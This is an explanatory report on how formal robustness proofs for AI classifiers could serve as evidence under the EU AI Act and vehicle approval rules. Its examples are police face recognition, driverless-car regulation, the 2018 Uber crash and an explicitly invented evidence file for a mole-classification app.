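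If a provider intends its system for police, immigration or asylum authorities, the market surveillance authority, which enforces the Act in that country, acts as the notified body. This prevents the provider from choosing among notified bodies, but the same authority must later supervise a product it approved. Once a full set of standards exists, a provider that follows them can choose self-assessment even for a police system, which removes the outside check before sale.

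A notified body's certificate lasts up to four years, but the watchlist may change every day. The Act requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that the original assessment did not foresee. Adding names is part of normal use, so it probably would not count as one. An assessor could still ask the provider to state the longest watchlist for which its error rates hold, and to test the system with lookalikes added to the list.

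### Better surveillance or fewer mistakes

Some critics of face recognition don't want it to work better. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, considers the technology too dangerous "whether it is fully accurate or not" (Guariglia, 2025, *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms*). A system that recognises people despite patterned glasses would also recognise a demonstrator who wears them for privacy. *Face De-Identification* treats such accessories as privacy tools, but under Article 15, the same glasses could count as an attack that the provider has to resist.

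One objection to face recognition in surveillance is that its errors harm innocent people. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports more than a dozen wrongful arrests in the United States linked to the technology in recent years. McConvey (2026), in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, describes a woman who spent six months in jail and alleges that North Dakota police relied on a false match without other evidence.

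Police in Kentucky arrested a man for cheque fraud after a face recognition match, but prosecutors dropped the charges when he showed that he had not been at the bank. According to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), a judge held in November that the constitution forbids arrests "based on nothing more than an uncorroborated conclusion by AI". In the EU, cheque fraud alone would not justify live identification. Police could probably search recorded footage for the suspect without permission, but could not base an arrest on the match alone.

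A robustness proof probably would not have prevented these arrests. None of the three reports attributes them to an adversarial example. If an innocent person's photograph is already within the match threshold, there is no correct answer to certify. Payne (2026), in *How AI-powered bungling by Florida cops cost a father his freedom*, links such cases to misuse of the tool and poor investigation. Checking an alibi would help more than a certificate, and better tests of whether the top match is right might too. *Are you In or Out (of gallery)?* (2025) proposes checking where the top-ranked person's other photographs appear in the ranking, since they should also rank high if the match is genuine. This worked even with blurred pictures and sunglasses, though it gives no guarantee.

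Protection against missed matches mainly helps the police, while protection against false matches helps everyone who walks past the camera. Article 15 does not distinguish between the two, but an assessor could set a strict requirement for false matches and a looser one for missed matches. This would answer part of the objection, because providers would not have to defeat every disguise. Only the limits on use in Articles 5 and 26 can help a demonstrator whom the system identifies correctly.

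## Approval of self-driving vehicles

Cars fall under Section B of Annex I of the AI Act, so the Act's robustness requirement, Article 15, can apply to them only through vehicle law. The Act sets no date for cars to meet this requirement, whereas police face recognition software has to meet it from December 2027.

### Which parts of the AI Act apply to cars

In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council reworded Article 2(2) of the Act, which lists the articles that apply to Section B products. The list contains Article 6(1) (which determines whether a system is high-risk), Article 60a (on tests in real conditions) and Articles 102 to 112 (most of which amend other laws), but not Article 15.

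One of those amendments added Article 11(3) to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/2144* (2019), which sets safety requirements for new vehicles. The new paragraph requires the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems "into account" when it adopts technical rules for automated vehicles. The AI Act added a similar clause to Regulation 2018/858, the framework law on vehicle approval. Neither clause sets a deadline, unlike the one for machinery. The preamble to the 2026 amendment, which is not legally binding, contains a more definite expectation that the sector laws will incorporate matching requirements "in due course".

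The clauses took effect on 27 July 2026. In March 2026, before the duty applied, the Commission had adopted two sets of changes to its rules on driverless vehicles, and neither preamble mentions the AI Act. The Commission does not appear to have adopted any vehicle rule under the new clauses since they took effect.

Article 60a lets member states permit road tests to check whether a vehicle's AI would meet Articles 8 to 15. A manufacturer could test a traffic-sign classifier this way years before having to comply with Article 15.

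Most cars that read speed limit signs are not self-driving, so Article 11(3) does not cover them. Regulation 2019/2144 requires new motor vehicles to have intelligent speed assistance, which alerts a driver who exceeds the limit. The system may get the limit from road signs, from maps or roadside signals, or from both, and the driver can override it or switch it off. Its performance targets must "avoid or minimise the error rate under real driving conditions", and the Commission must report on that error rate by July 2027. This requires accuracy only on average, so a system could meet the requirement and still misread a sign altered with stickers designed to cause an error.

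### The Commission's rules for driverless vehicles

A manufacturer seeking EU approval for a vehicle that drives without any supervision has to follow *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). It covers vehicles that carry people or goods within a set area, vehicles that run between two fixed points, and automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself.

The manufacturer must show that the automated driving system is free of unreasonable risk, which the Commission defines as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable situations. One part of the test is operational safety, which concerns hazards that arise even when nothing has broken. The Commission's examples include missed detections, fog, rain, shadows, sunlight and foreseeable errors by other road users. Mislabelling a sign in fog would be such a hazard.

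A comparison of overall risk can give a different result from a robustness certificate. A manufacturer could pass the comparison despite a known adversarial example if drivers would hardly ever encounter it. Even with a fully certified classifier, the manufacturer could fail if the car brakes too late.

On the application form, the manufacturer lists the conditions in which the system is designed to work, the acceptance criteria, the scenarios it selected, and the methods and tools it used to check the system. The list of methods is open-ended, so a manufacturer could include a formal proof. The manufacturer also gives the approved software an identification number, which could show exactly which network a certificate covers.

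Until 2026, manufacturers could register no more than 1,500 driverless vehicles of one type a year in the EU. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* began to lift this limit for valet parking only and added technical requirements for it. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* then added valet parking to the list of uses that can be approved in unlimited numbers.

The parking rules show how far current practice is from formal verification. The car may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in its way. This requirement is universal, like a certificate, but the authority checks it with selected tests. In one of them, the tester places the "smallest relevant object" at up to eight kinds of position, such as behind a curve or at the top of a ramp. The manufacturer specifies this object, which the European Commission defines as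 the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. Under a literal reading of this definition, a system that cannot detect a toddler could be tested with a larger dummy. The approval authority could refuse to accept this, because it sets the pass mark and can ask for more scenarios. The manufacturer still helps to decide how hard the test is, as a provider does when it chooses ε under Article 15.

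### The UN rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle regulations approved UN Regulation No. 185, the first worldwide rules for fully driverless systems. The formal notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives countries six months to object. The regulation fails if more than a fifth of them do. Otherwise it takes effect at the end of January 2027, later than UN News expected in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, which gave a wait of about a month. To make the regulation compulsory in the EU, the Commission would have to use a delegated act to add it to the list of UN regulations in EU vehicle law. Article 11(3) refers only to implementing acts, so the duty to consider the AI Act might not apply to that step.

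The UN's draft regulation uses a competent and careful human driver as the benchmark for automated driving systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, reports that Japan's representative, who helped lead the drafting, said the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its safety case and monitoring in use than on strict tests with pass marks.

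If competent drivers had one fatal crash in every 200 million kilometres, a self-driving system would have to drive about 600 million kilometres without one to show, by the 3/n rule, that it was no worse, and it could have to start again after a software update.

Manufacturers need an audited safety management system that covers the product's whole life, from design to withdrawal. The audit checks the organisation rather than the neural network.

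A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (Connected Automated Driving, 2026) describes the whole regulation as built around a safety case.

The manufacturer gathers evidence from simulations and from tests on tracks and public roads, and has to show that its simulations are credible. If a collision occurs in its tests, it has to analyse the root cause. The authority then runs its own confirmatory tests. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance allows assessors to base these tests on the claims in the safety case and to choose conditions inside, at the edge of or outside those the system is designed for.

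Manufacturers must keep measuring how self-driving vehicles perform after sale, report the results and store safety data on board. The Commission has presented research that used records of 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes to study warning signs that might predict crashes. According to GlobalAutoRegs, following distance separated crashes from normal driving with an AUC of 0.883, and time to collision did so with an AUC of 0.832. Neither measure would detect that a car on an empty road had misread a speed limit sign of 30 as 80.

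The guidance is not final. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026) gives March 2027 as the date for possible adoption. The published summaries of the regulation and the guidance describe simulation, scenarios and reporting in detail, but mention neither formal proof nor any measure of how robust a system's perception is. The Commission has proposed that the guidance assess test coverage, or how much of what a vehicle may encounter has been tested, by environment, driving skills, type of scenario and traffic rules. It acknowledges that none of these is enough alone. A certificate would add coverage of all the variations of an image within one scenario, which this list lacks.

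### ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800

Manufacturers can use the method in ISO 21448, a 2022 industry standard on the safety of the intended functionality. This concept is close to the Commission's idea of operational safety. It covers hazards that arise when a system works as built but its design or performance is not good enough for the situation. Engineers classify scenarios as known or unknown and as hazardous or not, and try to reduce the number of both known and unknown hazardous scenarios.

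Verification fits this scheme well because a counterexample turns an unknown hazard into a known one, and a certificate rules out a wrong label for a whole set of images without anyone checking each one. However, ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats, so a sticker placed to fool the classifier falls under separate security rules, such as UN Regulation No. 155. As with Article 15, the same proof could support both the safety and security parts of the file.

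ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies this approach and ISO 26262, the older standard on equipment faults, to AI in road vehicles. It covers training data, testing, the safety argument and monitoring after release. A PAS (publicly available specification) requires less agreement to publish than a full ISO standard. Neither document is a harmonised standard under the AI Act.

### The Uber crash of 2018

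On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road. In its 2019 report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed what the car's software had done.

The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, early enough for the car to stop. The software then repeatedly changed its classification of her, mostly based on data from lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser light.

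| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | None |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and other | Switches between none and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | None |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | None, but partly in the car's path |
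| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Each time the label changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions and therefore predicted that she would stay where she was. If the label lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or cyclist normally would. It never labelled her a pedestrian, and Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

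When the software finally detected the danger, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent needless emergency stops. The car began to slow 0.2 seconds before impact and hit the pedestrian at 63 km/h.

The lost history mattered because 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away and could still have stopped in time. From 72 km/h, or 20 metres per second, a car that brakes at 7 metres per second squared stops in 20²/(2 × 7), or about 29 metres. At 1.2 seconds before impact, the car was about 23 metres away and could no longer stop in time, but immediate braking would have cut the impact speed by more than half.

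The agency concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that the safety driver was looking at a phone instead of watching the road. It also criticised Uber's risk assessment and its supervision of drivers. Uber had switched off the emergency braking system that Volvo had built into the car.

### Would a certificate have prevented it?

A certificate of the kind researchers have proved for images would almost certainly not have prevented the crash, even though the changing labels look like a robustness failure. Such a certificate covers small changes to one image, but here the input kept changing as the woman walked and the car approached. Most of the labels also came from lidar measurements, which need their own perturbation sets.

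If a stronger proof had guaranteed a constant label, and that label had been "vehicle" or "bicycle", the software would have kept her tracking history but would probably still have expected her to move along the next lane. A constant label would have helped only if it had been correct, or if the prediction had given more weight to her actual movement than to the label.

Proving that a change of label never deletes an object's past positions would have been more useful. This property depends on a few rules in ordinary software, so engineers could check it without verifying a neural network. After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep the positions. A safety management system like those the UN now requires might have led somebody to ask earlier what happened when a label changed, and whether the one-second delay was acceptable.

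### A certificate in a vehicle's safety case

In a safety case, a certificate supports one narrow claim within a longer argument. Take the claim that a car will not speed because it misread a sign. The argument has at least five steps:

| What has to hold | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The car knows when it is outside its design conditions | Tests of the visibility estimate |
| The detector finds the sign | Road and track tests |
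| The classifier reads it correctly despite stated changes | Certificates for labelled test pictures |
| The software combines successive readings correctly | Ordinary software verification |
| The car chooses a legal speed and keeps to it | Software verification, simulation and track tests |

An example with invented numbers shows how much the third row can contribute. Suppose a car approaches 1,000 signs. The detector misses 10, and another 90 appear in fog or glare outside the certified range. If the classifier has a certified accuracy of 70% on the other 900, the proof covers about 630 approaches, provided that signs on the road resemble the test pictures. For the other 370, the manufacturer needs tests or a second source of information, such as a map.

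The certificate also has to match the rest of the safety case. If the safety case allows driving in fog that cuts contrast by half, but the certificate covers only a 40% loss, an assessor should notice the gap. The assessor could aim confirmatory tests at that gap and spend less time on conditions the proof already covers. Directing tests in this way may be the most practical use of a certificate in vehicle approval, since it requires no change to the rules.

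A robustness proof contributes less where a wrong label does little harm. If a car already limits its speed according to a map and slows down whenever the map and camera disagree, a provably robust sign classifier adds little safety. The manufacturer might do better to put the effort into detecting people, who don't appear on maps, but proofs are least developed for detection.

### One network from cameras to path

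Some developers now replace the separate steps with a single network that takes in camera images and returns a path for the car. Japan raised these end-to-end systems in the UN working group in October 2026. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan said that they respond flexibly to traffic and depend less on detailed maps, but that it is hard to see how they reach decisions, reproduce their behaviour or find the cause of an accident. Japan proposed identifying the issues first and then considering whether such systems need their own rules.

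Investigators could trace the error in the Uber case because the software recorded a label and a predicted path at each moment. A single network may produce no labels to record, which could make the cause of an error harder to find. A safety case for such a network also cannot use the five steps above, because steps two to four all happen inside the network.

Robustness also becomes harder to define when the output is a path instead of one of a fixed list of answers. A proof would have to limit how far the path can move, for example to no more than 10 centimetres for any image in S(x). Even with such a proof, the original path could be unsafe. The car could also end up much more than 10 centimetres off that path, because each new plan starts from the car's current position. For example, a sticker on the lens could shift every plan 10 centimetres to the left, and the shifts could add up unless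 the network steered back quickly enough.

Existing methods do not transfer easily to networks that plan a vehicle's path. Exact verification is already difficult for much smaller image networks. Randomized smoothing avoids that problem, but it needs a way to combine the network's outputs for noisy copies of the input. If half of the resulting paths pass an obstacle on the left and half pass it on the right, averaging them gives a path that runs into the obstacle.

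A manufacturer could instead add a small, separate program that checks each path before the car follows it and brakes if the path comes too close to anything. Engineers can prove much more about such a program than about the network. The proof would still depend on the sensors locating people and obstacles, but not on the system classifying them correctly. In Tempe, the car's radar located Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact.

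## Using a proof as evidence under the AI Act: a skin-lesion classifier

A certificate can play a more direct part in approving a medical classifier than in approving a car, because Article 15 is due to apply directly to medical devices from August 2028, unless the reform of device law changes this. For example, the provider of a phone app that classifies photographs of moles has to convince a notified body that the classifier's robustness is "appropriate", and would normally consult a technical standard to find out what that means.

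### The international standard on formal methods

In August 2023 the international standards organisations ISO and IEC published ISO/IEC 24029-2, a standard on proofs of this kind. In the process it describes, the developer models the network exactly, writes the requirement as a mathematical statement, and runs a formal method to check it (ISO/IEC, 2023).

The requirement refers to a domain, the set of inputs the network has to handle, described by measurable attributes. One ISO/IEC example is a set of pictures in which each face measures at least 40 by 40 pixels. The maker of a mole classifier might specify the cameras, the distance from the skin and the range of brightness. The standard requires the attributes to be clearly defined, but only recommends that the training data represent the data expected in use.

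The standard covers four properties:

- Stability is the extent to which the output stays the same when the input changes. For the app, this means that a mole keeps its label when the lamp gets brighter.
- Sensitivity is the extent to which the output varies when the input changes, for instance how far the app's score can move if brightness rises by 5%.
- Relevance ranks the inputs by their effect on the output. The pixels of the mole should matter more than a surgeon's pen mark beside it.
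- Reachability concerns whether an AI agent can get into a given set of states in its environment. This suits a network that steers a vehicle better than one that labels single pictures.

(The definition of sensitivity comes with a note that a more sensitive network is *less* likely to react to informative changes. This contradicts the definition and is probably a slip, since the 2022 draft had it the other way round.)

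Stability is the property closest to local robustness. A developer can ask a closed question about it, such as whether the variation stays under a threshold, or an open one, such as how large the stable domain is. For norm balls, the closed question is about a fixed ε, and the open one is about the largest ε that has a certificate.

The standard has little legal weight in the EU. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC helped to prepare it through their joint AI committee, but Tamponi and colleagues reported in 2025 that the two bodies had not adopted it as a European standard. Even if they did, it would also have to be cited in the Official Journal to become a harmonised standard. The European Commission notes in its formal request for standards that the presumption of compliance applies only to the requirements a standard covers. The app's provider can use 24029-2 to argue that its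 method reflects the state of the art, but the notified body is free to disagree.

Part 1 of the same series is a general overview, which CEN and CENELEC have adopted. It divides methods into statistical, formal and empirical. ISO/IEC (2025) have also circulated a draft of Part 3, on statistical methods.

### A European standard that has barely begun

The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas, one of which is robustness, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A provider who looks for the robustness standard under its best-known number, prEN 18229-2, will now find the wrong document. (The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.)

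In 2025 that number referred to a draft on accuracy and robustness. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the project list of the German standards institute DIN, dates the draft to 15 May. The Spanish AI supervisor AESIA uses the number in its non-binding guide to robustness. By July 2026 the number was used for a draft on transparency, according to *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. Accuracy and robustness became separate projects on 4 August 2026, and DIN lists accuracy as part 4 of the series and robustness as part 5.

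Other drafts are further along. In May 2026 the committee submitted two for enquiry, the stage at which national members comment. These were CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and the first part of the same series, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*.

| Subject | Number | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Published |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Enquiry began in May |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Enquiry began in May |
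| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | In development in July |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | In development in July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | In development in July |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project began in August |
| Robustness | prEN 18229-5 | Project began in August |

The whole set of standards was originally due in April 2025. According to the Council of the EU, a second request from the Commission moved the deadline to August 2026, so the separate robustness project began in the month the standard was due.

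The one finished standard, on quality management, does not help with robustness. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives 12 July 2026 as the date of its adoption and 14 October as the date it took effect. (iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a sales listing from before publication, still marked it "Not Harmonized".)

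The quality management standard gives some idea of how long the robustness standard may take. In October 2025, CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) announced that the enquiry on quality management would open within weeks, so about eight months passed between enquiry and adoption. At that pace, the robustness enquiry must open by the end of 2027 for the standard to be ready when the duties for medical devices begin, not counting the time the Commission needs to cite it.

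The same announcement introduced a shortcut. If the enquiry goes well, CEN and CENELEC can skip the formal vote, publish the standard and deal with the comments in the next version. If they use the shortcut for the robustness standard, and a hospital objects during the enquiry that its tests are too easy, the first edition will still contain those tests.

Outsiders also find it hard to follow the drafting. A non-governmental organisation complained in July 2025 that the Commission had not done enough to keep the process transparent, inclusive and accountable, given that private bodies write the standards. The Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, decided the case on 25 November 2026. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission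 reviews the substance of each standard before approving it, but encouraged it to press the standards bodies for more openness. Tamponi and colleagues note that copyright also restricts access to standards, so even after publication a patient may be unable to read the rules used to decide whether the mole app was robust enough.

### An invented evidence file

Until a robustness standard exists, the provider has to make its own argument. The app, provider and all figures in the following example are invented.

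The app shrinks each photograph to 96 by 96 pixels, sends it to the provider's server and labels the mole "suspicious" or "harmless". The perturbation set contains every picture of the form

x′ = cx + b + e,

where c changes the contrast by up to 10% either way, b changes the brightness by up to 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and e is a separate error of up to 1/255 for each colour value. A mid-grey value of 0.5 can then become anything from about 0.40 to 0.60, but all the values in the picture have to move almost in step.

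The provider ran a complete verifier on every correctly classified test picture, with a limit of 20 minutes each.

| Mole | Pictures | Correct | Proved robust | Counterexample | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspicious | 100 | 85 | 45 | 25 | 15 |
| Harmless | 900 | 835 | 655 | 105 | 75 |
| All | 1,000 | 920 | 700 | 130 | 90 |

Certified accuracy is 700/1,000, or 70%. If the verifier had proved the classifier robust in all 90 open cases, the figure would be 79%, so the classifier's robust accuracy on these pictures is between 70% and 79%.

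Another 1,000 pictures from the same source would give slightly different results. The usual 95% margin for a share p of n pictures is 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which is 2.8 percentage points for the 70% and 2.5 for the 79%. The provider can therefore claim a robust accuracy between about 67% and 82% across all pictures from that source. Most of that range comes from the unresolved pictures, so a longer time limit might narrow it more than a larger test set would.

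Certified accuracy is 73% for harmless moles but only 45%, give or take about 10 points, for suspicious ones, a weakness not visible in the overall figure. The result for suspicious moles cannot exceed 60% on this set. Article 9 requires thresholds to be set in advance. If the provider had set a pass mark of 65% for each label before the test, the app would pass for harmless moles and fail for suspicious ones, however the 15 open cases turn out.

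One remedy is for the provider to add a constant to the app's score for "suspicious", so that it calls more moles suspicious. This raises the margin on every suspicious mole by the same amount and lowers it on every harmless one. Some suspicious moles can then be certified, while some harmless ones lose their certificates. That is probably acceptable in a screening app, because a false alarm leads to a dermatologist visit, whereas a missed melanoma can be fatal.

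### What the file has to state

On its own, a claim of "70% certified accuracy" would be almost worthless as evidence, because an assessor could not tell what the provider had proved, or about which network. The table lists the information an assessor would need to check the claim and the articles it helps satisfy. Article 11 requires the technical documentation that the notified body examines. Article 9 covers risk management, Article 13 covers the instructions for use, and Article 15 covers robustness.

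| Item | Entry in the invented file | Articles | What an assessor could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation set | The formula and its three limits | 11, 15 | Check that the verifier's input files match it |
| Reason for the set | Repeated photographs of 200 moles, with the phone on a stand and the lamp and exposure varied | 9 | Photograph other moles and count the pictures outside the set |
| Pass mark | 65% for each label | 9 | Compare its date with that of the first test |
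| Test data | 1,000 pictures from four hospitals, with confirmed diagnoses | 11, 15 | Have specialists relabel a sample; bring new pictures |
| Model version | A hash of the network file | 11 | Compute the hash of the network on the server |
| Tool | Name, version and settings of the verifier | 11 | Repeat some proofs with another verifier |
| Hardware | One type of server, with fixed precision and order of operations | 11, 15 | Run test pictures on that server |
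| Time limit | 20 minutes per picture, 90 unresolved | 11 | Give some open cases more time |
| Results | The figures for each label | 13, 15 | Run all 130 counterexamples |
| Residual risk | Failures found, open cases and changes outside the set | 9, 13 | Ask doctors which changes are missing |

The hardware entry is there because of rounding errors. The provider classifies images on its own server instead of on customers' phones, so it has only one kind of computer to describe.

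A provider has more reason to keep the residual-risk entry short than any other. For this app, the entry should include the 80 unaltered pictures that the classifier got wrong, the 130 counterexamples, and everything outside the perturbation set, such as blur, hair, pen marks, an unfamiliar camera or skin tones rare in the test data. It should also mention deliberate attacks, because the file's certificates cover independent changes of at most one grey level, and Finlayson's team used about five against a melanoma classifier.

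The instructions for use need the same information in words a doctor can act on. They might state that for 45 of 100 suspicious moles, the app was right and a proof showed that no lighting change within the stated range could alter its answer. This wording is clearer than "certified accuracy" and lets the doctor see that the other 55 have no such guarantee.

### How much an assessor could recheck

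A notified body could check much of this file within a few days. Running the counterexamples takes seconds, and the assessor only has to confirm that each altered image is in the set and gets the wrong label.

The proofs take longer. If each needed four minutes, repeating all 700 would take almost two days of computing, but a random sample of 60, which would take four hours, may be enough. If a second verifier confirms all 60, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that at most about 5% of the 700 proofs, or 35, are wrong, and so that certified accuracy on the test set is at least about 66.5%. Meanwhile, the assessor can attack the other 640 pictures, since a single successful attack would show that a proof is faulty.

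To check whether the choice of perturbation set is justified, someone has to judge whether 200 moles under a few lamps represent the places where people will use the app. The assessor cannot do this by rerunning a program, and it takes more knowledge of dermatology than of verification.

### Attacks on the pictures without a proof

The 90 unresolved pictures need other evidence. *On the Formal Robustness Evaluation for AI-based Industrial Systems* (Khedher, Awadid and colleagues, 2024) recommends that industrial developers start with formal verification. Where the network or the data make verification infeasible, developers should attack the network instead. If the attacks succeed, they should strengthen the network, for example by adversarial training.

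If the second-stage attacks in the invented file defeated 20 of the 90 open cases, the upper limit on robust accuracy would fall from 79% to 77%, and the certified figure would stay at 70%.

For single pictures, it makes sense to reverse the first two stages and run the attack before the proof. An attack usually takes seconds and a proof may take minutes, so attacking first avoids many proof attempts that would be bound to fail. The final counts mean the same in either order.

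The third stage creates extra work for a provider that relies on proofs. Adversarial training produces a new network, and all 700 certificates apply only to the old one. If the provider trains on the 130 counterexamples, it also can't use the test set as an independent test anymore, because the network has learned from altered versions of the test pictures. The new file would need new test pictures as well as new proofs. The same applies to the adjustment to the "suspicious" score, if the provider chose the constant by looking at the test results.

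### Legal duties and the tests that go with them

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) gives providers a checklist for the whole Act, not only robustness. It groups the duties under 11 requirements, breaks each into smaller ones, and attaches methods for checking them. Each method is either a control, such as a documented procedure, or a test, and applies to the data, the model, the company's processes or the final product. The paper tries the scheme on a system the truck maker Scania is developing to detect cyberattacks inside vehicles.

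For Article 15 they list seven methods:

- stress testing
- monitoring for changes in the data
- deliberately causing faults
- backup components
- red teaming, in which testers play the attacker
- handing control to a person
- checking that confidence matches accuracy

The list does not include formal proof. They cite ISO/IEC 24029-2 elsewhere, including for the validation evidence in the technical documentation, where the invented file would belong.

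Buscemi and colleagues may have left out proofs because they define tests as empirical evaluations and controls as matters of process. A proof is neither, though it is closest to a test of the model. The omission matters for resistance to attack, where red teaming is the only method they list. A provider could tick that item after a weak attack that found nothing, and Athalye's team showed how often that happens. Buscemi and colleagues do not claim their list is exhaustive, so a notified body could add a line for certificates without departing from their approach. It would also have to add the standards for medical devices, because they left out sector-specific rules.

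### Who should choose the perturbation set

In the invented file, the provider chose the perturbation set, the pass mark and the test pictures. A competitor could choose a contrast range of 2% instead of 10%, report a certified accuracy of 85% and appear to have the better app.

Tamponi and colleagues want standards for each field to limit this freedom. They argue that the relevant changes depend on the use, the data and the type of model. To show how much can differ between similar products, they compare two published classifiers of medical images. One detects kidney cancer in tissue slides, and its developers tested it with six kinds of adversarial attack at three strengths each. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis in chest X-rays, and its developers trained it on X-rays from a Chinese hospital and tested it on American ones. Although both teams spoke of robustness, neither test could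 have replaced the other.

They propose a general standard for vocabulary and principles, and below it a standard for each field that lists the changes that matter there, their causes and suitable countermeasures. The standards bodies would also keep a public collection of recommended tests and benchmarks, to which providers could add methods and experiences between official updates. A dermatology standard might name the cameras and lamps to cover and set a minimum range for contrast, which would make the figures for different mole apps comparable.

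The Commission's research centre prefers a few general standards, with rules for particular sectors only where strictly necessary, but expects the general standards to be clear and prescriptive enough for specific uses. Tamponi and colleagues call this "a hardly feasible ambition". Their view has some support, since the Commission asks for specifications for particular uses, where relevant, in its formal request for standards.

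Their plan would be slow to carry out. More than three years after the first request, the committee has not produced a general standard on robustness, and separate ones for dermatology, radiology and face recognition would take much longer. Providers also have an interest in contributing easy tests to a shared collection. A general standard could achieve part of the aim sooner by requiring every provider to publish its perturbation set and the reasons for choosing it. Hospitals could then see the competitor's 2%, and notified bodies could ask why it was so small.

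### Changes that nobody meets in practice

Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that work on small, exactly defined changes deals with threats that hardly anyone faces. With the mole app, somebody who wants a wrong answer can photograph a different mole, and an honest user is far more likely to take a blurred picture than one in which every colour value has shifted by one level in the worst possible direction.

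One reply is that a perturbation set need not be a norm ball. ISO/IEC use the example of rotating a picture by up to 5 degrees, and recommend "relevant proxy specifications" for changes in the surroundings. The contrast and brightness terms in the invented file are proxies of this kind, so the provider can measure how good they are. Suppose it asks clinic staff to photograph 400 moles twice with a handheld phone, and the second picture lies inside the set around the first in only 40 cases, because a small change of angle moves the edge of the mole by a pixel or two, which changing the contrast cannot reproduce. If the 70% certified accuracy also holds for those 40, the proofs cover about 7% of repeat photographs, and the objection is largely right about this file. The provider could add rotation, shifts and scaling to the set, but would almost certainly get fewer certificates.

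Deliberate fraud is a better reason to care about faint changes. The dermatologist in Finlayson's example, who wants an insurer to approve surgery, needs an altered picture that still matches the patient. But fraud is a reason to value the certificates only if they cover changes as large as the attacker's, and the certificates in the invented file cover only smaller ones.

The objection also has less force against counterexamples than against proofs. If a more realistic set contains the original one, it also contains all 130 counterexamples, but the 700 proofs cover only the original set. The provider therefore knows, without further work, that robust accuracy on these pictures cannot exceed 79% for any set that contains the original.

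The provider can also test whether a counterexample would occur by accident. For each of the 130 pictures, it draws 10,000 random combinations of contrast, brightness and pixel error from the set. If the label never changes, accidental variation of that kind causes the error at most about 3 times in 10,000, and the counterexample matters mainly as a possible attack, which paragraph 5 of Article 15 covers. If the label changes 500 times, an ordinary lamp could cause the error in one photograph out of 20, and the provider has a problem under paragraph 4 that it should fix before sale.
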